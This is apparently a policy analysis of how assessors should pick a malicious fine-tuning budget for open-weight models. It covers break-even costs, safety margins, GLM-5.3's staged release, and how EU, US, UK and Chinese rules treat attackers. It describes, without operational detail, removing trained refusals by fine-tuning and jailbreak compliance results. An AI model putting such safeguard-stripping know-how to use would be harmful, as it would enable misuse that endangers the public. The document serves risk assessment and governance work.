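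With a stronger test, assessors don't have to guess how much better attackers are than the testers. They also avoid failing harmless models, which a wide margin can do. With a threshold of 60 and a margin of 13 points, a model that scores 48 would need stronger safeguards even if nobody could ever get it above 50.

Testers need a real advantage over attackers, and developers seldom give them one. Removing the model's refusals gives testers no advantage if any attacker can do the same. OpenAI's in-house training methods probably gave its gpt-oss testers an advantage over most attackers, but a smaller developer may have nothing comparable. A successful test also creates a more dangerous model, which the developer has to keep secure.

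The testers' advantage doesn't last, either. Redwood Research points out that a developer probably can't assemble a team that matches the whole machine-learning research community, whose improvements can make an open-weight model more dangerous over time. If the testers' methods get ten times as much out of each dollar as public methods do, and public methods improve threefold a year, the public methods will catch up in about two years. In the earlier example, the tenfold advantage would reduce the three-year shortfall from 55 to 5.5, or from 1,480 to 148, so the developer would still need a margin.

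For an open-weight release, it is better to use both. A developer can match the attacker's present budget by spending more, hiring specialists and using its best methods, so it has little reason to guess at that part. The margin should cover what the developer can't buy today, which is cheaper compute and methods that don't exist yet. In the example, spending $1 million on the test would remove the factor of 20 and leave only the factor of 2.7 or 74 that accounts for the passage of time.

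### How far ahead to look

The period an assessment has to cover depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model later. Nobody can recall published weights, and an attacker budget that is right for the month of release will be too small for every later year. An assessment of an open-weight release therefore has to use the attacker's budget in the last year in which someone could do more harm with these weights than with whatever else is available by then.

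Choosing that year is difficult. If a developer stops counting at 18 months because it expects a better open-weight model by then, that model may never appear, or may have safeguards that last longer. And if every developer relied on the next release to make its own model irrelevant, none would have to take responsibility for the overall risk. To avoid such a "race to the bottom", Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' language models from the baseline used to measure the risk Anthropic's models added.

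For a hosted model, the assessment only has to hold until the next review, provided the developer hosting it is willing to act on the results. Redwood Research recommends assuming that conditions stay fixed between reviews, then repeating the tests as methods improve. With a review every six months, the shortfall in the example is 24 or 41, depending on how fast costs fall. Even a large error in that rate therefore changes the shortfall by less than a factor of two. Over three years, the same uncertainty makes a 27-fold difference.

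A shorter horizon requires the provider to do its reviews on time. If it skips two, the margin has to cover 18 months instead of six. The provider also needs to review early if someone publishes a much better method, since that could use up the margin in a week.

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer can't revoke their access. The safety margin in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered theft in the months after testing, but a thief can keep the weights for years. An assessor should therefore set a margin that covers what customers could do by the next review date, and what any group that could plausibly steal the model could do by the last year of concern.

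## How does the chosen budget decide which models pass?

An assessor can combine the break-even budget, the assumed attacker budget and the safety margin in one rule. A model passes if

B* > B<sub>assumed</sub> × m,

where m is the safety margin, stated as a multiple of cost. In words, the cheapest way of bringing the model to the capability threshold has to cost more than the assumed attacker could spend, even after the assessor has multiplied that attacker's budget by the margin.

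### A worked example

Suppose testers fine-tune an invented model at several levels of spending and find that its score on a biology test follows

S(B) = 50 + 4 × log<sub>10</sub>(B / $1,000)

for budgets of $1,000 or more. The model scores 50 after $1,000 of fine-tuning and gains 4 points with every tenfold increase in spending. If the threshold is 60, the missing 10 points take 2.5 tenfold increases, so B* is $1,000 × 10<sup>2.5</sup>, or about $316,000.

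| Assumed budget | Safety margin | B* must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | None | $100,000 | Pass |
| $1 million | None | $1 million | Fail |
| $100,000 | Tenfold | $1 million | Fail |

Assessors who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether to release the model. With a budget of $100,000, the model passes if the margin is below about 3.2. It passes with a margin that covers three years of cheaper hardware at the rate given earlier (a factor of 2.7), but fails if the margin also covers better algorithms over those years (a combined factor of 74).

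Errors in the score matter as much as the choice of budget. The true B* is $100,000 if the testers missed 2 points that a better method would have found, and $1 million if they scored the model 2 points too high. A 5-point error, as large as the standard error on one of the gpt-oss virology tests, would change B* by a factor of about 18.

### When the budget matters

The next table applies the illustrative compute budgets of a skilled developer, a professional team and a well-resourced actor to four invented models. The threshold is still 60.

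| Model | Score at $17,000 | Score at $415,000 | Score at $3 million | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat curve, well below the threshold | 50.6 | 51.3 | 51.7 | Passes at every budget |
| Flat curve, already above the threshold | 61.6 | 62.3 | 62.7 | Fails at every budget |
| The worked example | 54.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 | Passes only at $17,000 |
| Steep curve | 49.8 | 60.9 | 67.8 | Passes only at $17,000 |

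Assessors could skip the argument about budgets for the two models with flat curves, but the budget determines whether the other two pass. The steep curve gains 8 points per tenfold increase in budget. It has the same B* as the worked example, but an attacker whose budget exceeds B* ends up much further past the threshold. Testers can measure its B* more precisely, though, since a 2-point error changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.8.

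The hardest case is a nearly flat curve just below the threshold. If a model scored 59 at $1,000 and gained 0.4 points per tenfold increase, B* would again be $316,000, but a 2-point error would change B* by a factor of 100,000. An assessor should treat such a model as being at the threshold, whatever its B*.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a real example of how much further training can add. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on software, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. GLM-5.2's weights were already open, so other people had the same starting point. Anyone who tested GLM-5.2 with a small fine-tuning budget could have missed that 30-point gain.

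Most attackers lack Z.ai's staff and resources, and the company has not published what the training cost. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the training tasks and, in some cases, the reward signals. A well-funded attacker in 2026 might therefore avoid the shortage of hacking exercises that may have limited OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss.

### From one attacker to many

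The pass rule treats everyone with more than the assumed budget as if they did not exist. An assessor can avoid this by adding up the attackers in each tier:

E = the sum, over all tiers, of N × a × q(B*).

N is the number of actors in the tier, a is the yearly chance that a given actor tries to retrain the model for harm, and q(B*) is the share of those attackers who can afford B*. E is the expected number of attackers per year who get the model past the threshold. All the numbers below are invented, and B* is set at $316,000.

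| Tier | Actors | Chance of trying | Expected attempts | Share who can afford B* | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Skilled developers | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Professional teams | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Well-resourced actors | 100 | 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 |

The total is 0.8 successes a year, nearly all from the two tiers with the most money. The total would be 9.2 if B* were $10,000 and if everyone in the higher tiers and 80 percent of the skilled developers could afford it. The assessor still has to decide what total is acceptable, but no longer has to pick one attacker to represent all of them.

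The expected total is much larger if attackers might publish their unsafe derivatives. Suppose each successful group has a 5 percent chance of publishing its model. The chance of a publication in a given year is then about 4 percent (0.8 × 0.05). If it happens, all 111 people and groups who want to misuse the model can do so without any training of their own. This adds about 4.4 to the expected total (0.04 × 110), more than five times as much as the attackers who do their own training. At 4 percent a year, the chance of at least one publication within ten years is 34 percent.

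The size of the model limits this effect. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 gigabytes of memory as the minimum for running that model, far more than a home graphics card has. If only a tenth of the ordinary users in the example could run the derivative, it would add 0.8 instead of 4.4.

This method's weakness is that nobody knows N or a, and either can change after release, for instance if a widely reported attack inspires imitators. The single-budget rule has the same problem, because its users make the same guesses when they choose a budget, without writing them down.

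### Comparing a model with what is already available

So far, the rule judges a model on its own. Many developers ask instead about marginal risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that this is the right way to evaluate openness. When attackers can fine-tune, the comparison should be

added capability = S<sub>new</sub>(B) − the highest S(B) of any existing model,

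with the same budget on both sides.

OpenAI spent its fine-tuning budget on gpt-oss and none of it on competing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the competing models could do at worst. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much a browser or fine-tuning might add to an open model. Fine-tuning only gpt-oss made it look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was, so the gap does not weaken OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little. But it also means that attackers may already have had access to more dangerous models than anyone had measured.

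A developer that compares a new model with the best existing model without fine-tuning either one can underestimate or overestimate how much the new model adds. Suppose the new model scores 52 as released and 66 after $1 million of fine-tuning, while the existing model scores 51 and 58. The new model adds 1 point without fine-tuning and 8 points at $1 million.

Thinking Machines Lab made a marginal comparison before it released Inkling. The company describes training the model to comply with harmful requests, but does not mention training it in biology or hacking. The comparison therefore covers attackers who remove refusals, but provides little evidence about those who add skills. The company calls a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it,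 would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The choice of existing models to compare against can determine the result before testing starts. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scores 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and more than 76 percent for the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 therefore adds 22 points over Kimi K3 but seems to add nothing over the closed models. The comparison with Kimi K3 is more relevant to attackers who cannot get past the closed models' safeguards. An assessor who counts closed models as already available should have to show that attackers can use them for the harm in question.

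Small improvements can also add up. The table shows a series of hypothetical open-weight releases, each 2 points better than the last at a budget of $100,000, so every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the one before.

| Release | Score after $100,000 of fine-tuning | Break-even budget |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 52 | $10 million |
| 1 | 54 | $3.2 million |
| 2 | 56 | $1 million |
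| 3 (the worked example) | 58 | $316,000 |
| 4 | 60 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 62 | $32,000 |

After five releases, the cost of reaching the threshold has fallen more than 300-fold. Release 4 would have failed an absolute test at $100,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation, and CFG criticised OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss for resting on "a moving target". Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

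An absolute test has the opposite fault of being too strict. Once a model that crosses the threshold is public, blocking an equally dangerous one protects hardly anyone, and the developer loses the benefits of release. A sensible compromise is to apply the absolute test first and excuse a failing model only if attackers can already cross the threshold with another model at the same cost or less. This rule stops the chain at release 4, which would cut the lowest cost of crossing the threshold from $316,000 to $100,000.

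This compromise requires someone to fine-tune the older models too. Zhang notes that shared baselines for marginal risk are often hard to establish. Without them, each developer can choose the comparison models and the fine-tuning budget that make its own model look harmless.

### What each mistake costs

If the assumed budget is too low, dangerous models pass. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt guesses that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. At $1 million to $10 million per death, that is $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year.

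Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year. Exactly 0.1 percent would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would take about 0.33 percent. Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

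If the assumed budget is too high, useful models never get released. This hurts defenders, among others. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards had stopped American frontier models from helping. It also hurts safety researchers. Thinking Machines Lab points out that these researchers learned how easily refusals can be removed only because they could study open weights directly. Other users need a model they can run on their own machines to protect sensitive data, or one they can adapt to a language that large developers neglect.

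As with gpt-oss, Greenblatt thinks the research benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because outside research could reduce the risk that humans later lose control of much more powerful AI systems. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent. Even so, he does not advocate such releases, since the deaths are likely and the benefit is uncertain. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely could accept all his figures on bioterrorism and still conclude that the model should stay closed.

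The relative cost of the two mistakes can guide the choice of budget. Let p be the probability that attackers who matter can afford B*. Releasing the model is a mistake if they can, and blocking it is a mistake if they can't. The assessor should release only if

p < cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a wrong release).

If a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong block, the limit is 1/20, or 5 percent, so the assessor should assume a budget that they are 95 percent sure attackers cannot exceed. Assuming the typical attacker's budget in effect treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A budget chosen to meet the limit already allows for uncertainty about attackers' money and future costs, so adding a separate margin for it would count that uncertainty twice.

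The answer also depends on how long the model is blocked. Withholding a model forever may forfeit large benefits, but withholding it for a month while testers do more work usually doesn't, because the developer can still publish the weights afterwards. A short delay can therefore be right even when p is small.

### Four possible outcomes

The assumed budget depends on the form of access, so an assessor has more choices than release and refusal. The table applies the pass rule to the worked example, using a B* of $316,000 and a tenfold margin throughout. The $20,000 for hosted fine-tuning is an invented figure for how much useful training an attacker could get past the service's limits.

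| Outcome | Assumed attacker budget | Result for the worked example | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | $100,000, with the full weights | Fails, since B* would have to exceed $1 million | No |
| Staged release | $20,000 at first, $100,000 once the weights are public | Passes the hosted stage, fails the last one | Until the weights are public |
| Hosted access only | $20,000 | Passes, since B* exceeds $200,000 | Yes, for customers |
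| No release | None for customers, but thieves need a separate budget | No customer test needed | Yes |

The same model can thus be safe enough to offer as a service but too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, and Thinking Machines Lab wants developers to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. The company says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage. One answer is the pass rule, which would require the developer, before widening access, to show that the model passes at the next stage's budget.

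Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. They would publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. A green model must stay acceptably safe after malicious fine-tuning, so the boundary between green and yellow depends on the assumed budget, which the developer chooses.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

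Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, citing the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. It planned to spend two more weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards while selected security partners had access. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time they knew of that a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

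The decision was controversial. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing closed models, but the concern is reasonable. There was also some evidence against it. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models did so on 20 on average with their safeguards off. This is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests.

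The delay gave defenders a short head start but did not change B*. Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. An attacker who downloads the weights can omit these systems and remove the trained refusals with a little fine-tuning. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the published model. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads in one month.

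The licence adds little protection against attackers. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), only organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review, and only if they want to offer the model as a service. Smaller companies can host, fine-tune and sell it without a review.

It is unclear whether Z.ai's safety evaluations included malicious fine-tuning, but two weeks would have been long enough for a substantial test. A developer with about 410 GPUs could use as much compute in two weeks as the illustrative professional team uses in three months. The developer could also test at a tenth and a hundredth of that amount to estimate the slope of the curve, and publish a break-even budget along with the weights.

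## What budgets do laws and government testing bodies use?

The main European, Californian and New York rules do not specify how much data, compute or money to assume a malicious fine-tuner has. Some describe the attacker without giving numbers, and others do not mention one. Several contain precise figures for fine-tuning compute, but these determine who has legal duties or which models a law covers. A developer with two weeks to test an open-weight model, as Z.ai had with GLM-5.3, would therefore find little official help in choosing an attacker budget.

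### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with weapons and large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. The chairs who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

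The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and it lists fine-tuning as one of the methods. They must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Each signatory writes its own risk scenarios, so it also chooses the attackers it has to match, and a lone graduate student is much easier to match than a state weapons programme.

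The word "capabilities" can also be read in different ways. A developer with excellent training methods might match a $3 million attacker while spending far less. Another might claim to have matched that attacker because its staff are equally skilled, even if it gave them only a few thousand dollars of compute. The Code requires "adequate compute budgets" for test teams but does not define adequate. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods, which is about as long as METR's example protocol allows. This figure applies to the testers' time, not the attacker's.

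A signatory can't assume that refusals will stay in place. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safety measures, and evaluators must have access to such a version if it exists. Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the developer plans to release the model. An open-weight release should therefore face a harder test than a hosted one, though the Code does not specify how many training steps or examples the safeguards should withstand.

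The Code also gives no size or formula for the safety margin. The margin must allow for testers failing to draw out everything the model can do, for improvements after the assessment, and for people getting around the safeguards. A signatory could meet the wording with a 2-point margin or a 20-point one, provided it could justify the choice.

The signatory has to give that justification to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its report must describe the margin, how testers elicited the model's abilities, and the resources they had. The AI Office may therefore learn what budgets companies use, even though the Code doesn't set one. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may not learn what the budgets are.

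The Code specifies a budget for only one kind of attacker. Its glossary defines "non-state external threats" as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This definition closely resembles RAND's OC3 category, and both describe people trying to break into a company. The related security duties end once the developer publishes the weights, so the budget stops applying at the point when anyone can begin fine-tuning the model.

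### The one-third guideline

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties, rather than how much fine-tuning to assume an attacker can do. Their indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

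If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10<sup>23</sup>. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so a company that adds medical training to a model does not have to document how someone else pretrained it.

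The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, and it wants to treat modifiers equally whatever the size of the model they start from. That aim is sensible for a rule about paperwork, but the threshold corresponds to very different sums of money depending on the original model. The table below assumes $3 per GPU-hour and the same efficiency as O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining.

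| Original model | Approximate training cost | One third of it | Illustrative attackers who could exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> operations | $210,000 | $69,000 | Professional team, well-resourced actor |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | $21 million | $6.9 million | None, with the well-resourced actor at $3 million |
| About 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | $300 million | $100 million | None |

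Hardly any known attack comes close to the threshold at which the attacker would count as a provider. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack would have needed about 600 times as many tokens to reach it, and attacks that only removed refusals were even smaller. The Commission expects few current modifications to meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, it is harder to say who counts as the modifier. In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and gives this situation as an example. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers might therefore remain responsible for a version trained on a customer's data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

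### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closer to requiring developers to state an attacker budget. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

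Both conditions had to hold, and the compute condition was probably harder to meet. The bill's limits for new models, $100 million and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, imply that 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cost $30 million. At that price, a fine-tuner could have spent almost three times the $10 million limit without taking on a developer's duties.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that a person who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute would have had no obligations under the bill. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* gives the same reading and adds that the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

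The bill's final wording was less clear. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning stayed within the compute limit and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes the $100 attacks that researchers have shown to work. Another clause covered modified copies, but only if the changes were "unrelated to fine-tuning". A court might have concluded that the legislature meant to include cheap fine-tuning, or that the developer's duties for the original model made it responsible, but the veto meant no court had to decide.

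The testing duties were broader than the definition. Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a protocol describing how its tests would assess "the risks associated with post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, adding tools or data, removing safeguards and combining the model with other software. An assessor who followed this list would have had to budget for the cheap, non-training methods in the Princeton hacking study as well as for GPUs.

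According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft of the bill defined "hazardous capability" to include abilities that "would not manifest but for fine tuning" and other post-training changes. The definition therefore ruled out a fine-tuning budget of zero, but the passage the committee described set no upper limit on the attacker's effort.

The final bill mentioned "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" in its cybersecurity rules, which covered theft and unsafe modification of models the developer controlled. It defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, but didn't specify an amount. It did not require the developer to assume the same adversary when testing what people could do with published weights.

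SB 1047 would probably have forced developers to reveal their budgets, though. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether developers had followed it. Developers would also have had to hire an auditor every year from 2026 and record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. They could hardly have met these requirements without recording how much fine-tuning their testers did. They would also have had to reassess their procedures annually, which would have given them a chance to account for cheaper compute and better methods.

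The standard for judging that effort was "reasonable care", which depended partly on how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This comparison could have raised the standard if one company tested extensively. But if no company fine-tuned its models before release, each could have pointed to the others as evidence that it had done enough.

### What SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require instead

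California's next attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a law centred on disclosure, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. SB 53 has no equivalent of the $10 million threshold for fine-tuners.

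It still counts fine-tuning and other later modifications toward the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that determines which models it covers. A developer that pretrained a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning would cross that threshold. The threshold measures the compute used in the whole project and is unrelated to the extra compute an attacker might use after release.

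According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, including the risk of a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This definition doesn't describe the person who receives the help. Malicious fine-tuning is surely foreseeable for an open-weight model, but the law leaves the question of how much spending is foreseeable to the developer's framework and, if a dispute arises, to the courts.

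New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same definition. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment removed a dollar-cost limit and a separate test for distilled models (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The remaining threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

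Now that the distillation test has been dropped, a small, capable model made by distillation may fall below the threshold. The law would then not require anyone to assess the model, regardless of what an attacker could do with it.

California and New York reserve their heaviest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how much testing a company can afford, but it poorly predicts how dangerous the company's model could become. A start-up with modest sales could publish the weights of a very capable model and face lighter duties than a large company that keeps a similar model on its own servers.

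### Why a line for responsibility is not a forecast

A legislature that draws a line between an original developer and a modifier is deciding who should carry legal duties, whereas an assessor who chooses an attacker budget is estimating what people might actually do. The legislature may set the line high to protect small businesses or avoid duplicate paperwork. If California had raised its limit from $10 million to $20 million to help start-ups, the amount a terrorist group could spend would not have changed.

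These limits are easy to confuse with attacker budgets because both are often amounts of fine-tuning compute. Under SB 1047, which set its limit at $10 million, the developer's duty was to take reasonable care and avoid unreasonable risk, so it did not have to guarantee that a model would remain safe after $10 million of malicious training. It could have argued, for example, that an attacker with $9 million and a willingness to break the law was very unlikely. The developer also had to consider attackers who spent more than the limit, because its protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that could enable critical harm, which includes fine-tuning above the limit.

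The Commission comes closest to mixing a rule about responsibility with a claim about what a developer can predict. It justifies giving duties to a modifier above the one-third line by arguing that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the systemic risk.

The claim is plausible for an honest modifier whose plans the developer doesn't know, but less convincing for attackers. A developer can estimate how S(B) rises with spending, and that estimate doesn't become impossible at 33 percent of the training compute. For the smallest model in the table, this threshold is only $69,000, so a developer could run the test itself. For a $300 million model, the developer might struggle to foresee what an attacker could do with even $3 million, or 1 percent.

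A signatory to the Code of Practice therefore shouldn't use the guideline to limit its tests. The Code requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of relevant misuse actors, with no cut-off at one third. If a signatory's risk scenario includes a state with enough compute to exceed that threshold, the signatory still has to match the state's ability to elicit dangerous behaviour. The signatory also shouldn't assume that attackers will need close to a third.

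Legal thresholds also change at different rates from the amount of training a budget can buy. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that a California agency could have updated the bill's compute limits but not its dollar limits, which would have risen only with consumer prices. At the rate of hardware progress given earlier, $10 million would buy about 2.7 times as much training after three years. A modifier spending that amount could then have mounted a much larger attack, while the law would have treated them almost the same as before.

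### American and British testing bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the attacker more directly than these laws do. It published drafts of its voluntary guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and January 2025. In the drafts, NIST asks developers to identify who might misuse a model and consider how those people could get around its safeguards, including by changing the model. NIST gives no standard amount of compute or data, so each developer has to set a budget based on its own description of the attacker.

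NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek open-weight models, covering their general abilities, their resistance to jailbreaks and how easily hidden instructions could hijack agents built on them. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models used for comparison. CAISI's published results do not include malicious fine-tuning.

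Anti-refusal training could not have raised compliance much in a model that already complied 94 percent of the time. But the tests provide no evidence about whether an attacker could have taught the models new biology or hacking skills. An assessor should treat such results as a measure of S(0) plus clever prompting, and should not compare them with results from a fine-tuned model such as OpenAI's version of gpt-oss.

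In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. Under these, a developer first states which outcomes its safeguards should prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them, then gathers evidence that the safeguards meet those requirements. The stated assumptions could include an attacker's budget, but the institute leaves the amount to the developer. A separate protocol from the institute covers how to run elicitation experiments rigorously, but it doesn't specify how much effort an attacker would make.

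The institute has gone further in its research on open-weight models. In the institute's 2025 overview of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues, who include several of its staff, list model tampering evaluations as one approach, alongside filtering training data, tamper-resistant training, staged release and tracing modified copies. Institute researchers also worked on O'Brien and colleagues' filtering study, which gives its attack an unusually precise fine-tuning budget for work involving a government body. But the researchers chose that budget for an experiment, and the institute has not made it a standard for other developers.

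### Chinese standards

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has focused on dividing responsibility. Tse and colleagues report that it recommends closer cooperation between developers of open-source models and the communities that use them, to strengthen risk disclosure rules, clearly define prohibited uses and clarify security obligations. As they describe it, the recommendation includes no attacker budget or attacker profile.

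Tse and colleagues' own framework, which is not a Chinese national standard, requires developers to test what a well-resourced actor could extract, but it doesn't state an amount of compute. Tse and colleagues also observe that international efforts have not yet produced risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Without a threshold, an official attacker budget would not be enough to decide which models should pass.

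### The rules compared

| Text or body | Status in December 2026 | Fine-tuning budget | Description of the attacker | What its main figures are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties | None | Misuse actors relevant to the developer's risk scenarios | €1 million describes outside groups attacking a company's security |
| European Commission guidelines | Not legally binding | None | None | One third of training compute decides when a modifier becomes a provider |
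| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | None | Sophisticated actors, in the cybersecurity rules | $10 million and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations divide responsibility |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | None in its definition of catastrophic risk | 10<sup>26</sup> operations decide which models it covers |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | None | None in its definition of a frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> operations decide which models it covers |
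| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary guidance, published in draft | None | Left to the developer to specify | No spending figure |
| CAISI tests of DeepSeek | Published in 2025 | None, with no malicious fine-tuning reported | Users of jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Scores for the models without retraining |
| UK AI Security Institute principles | Voluntary guidance | None | Left to the developer to specify | No spending figure |
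| UK AI Security Institute research | Experiments, not a standard | 305 million tokens in the filtering study | Someone with the weights and relevant scientific papers | Measuring how long a safeguard lasts |
| TC260 recommendation | Recommendation | None | None | No spending figure |

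## Who should set the budget?

Since these laws and official bodies set no figure, each developer decides what kind of attacker to assume, runs the tests and judges the result. An outside evaluator, a government institute, a standards body or a legislature could take over part of that work. They know different things about attackers and models, and each has its own reasons to prefer a high or a low budget.

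### The developer

A developer knows more than anyone else about what fine-tuning can do to its model. It has its own training methods, knows what it filtered out of the data and can measure how the model's test score rises with spending on fine-tuning. It usually knows much less about terrorist groups or state weapons programmes.

The developer also benefits if its model passes. The model in the worked example passes against a $100,000 attacker and fails against a $1 million one. People who have already seen those results and want a pass can sincerely find the $100,000 attacker more realistic. A company that sells only closed models benefits from a higher budget when it applies to open-weight competitors, because their models are then more likely to fail.

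Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. But Anthropic writes in the same policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Until then, it suggests, standards organisations and auditors might do this through voluntary schemes.

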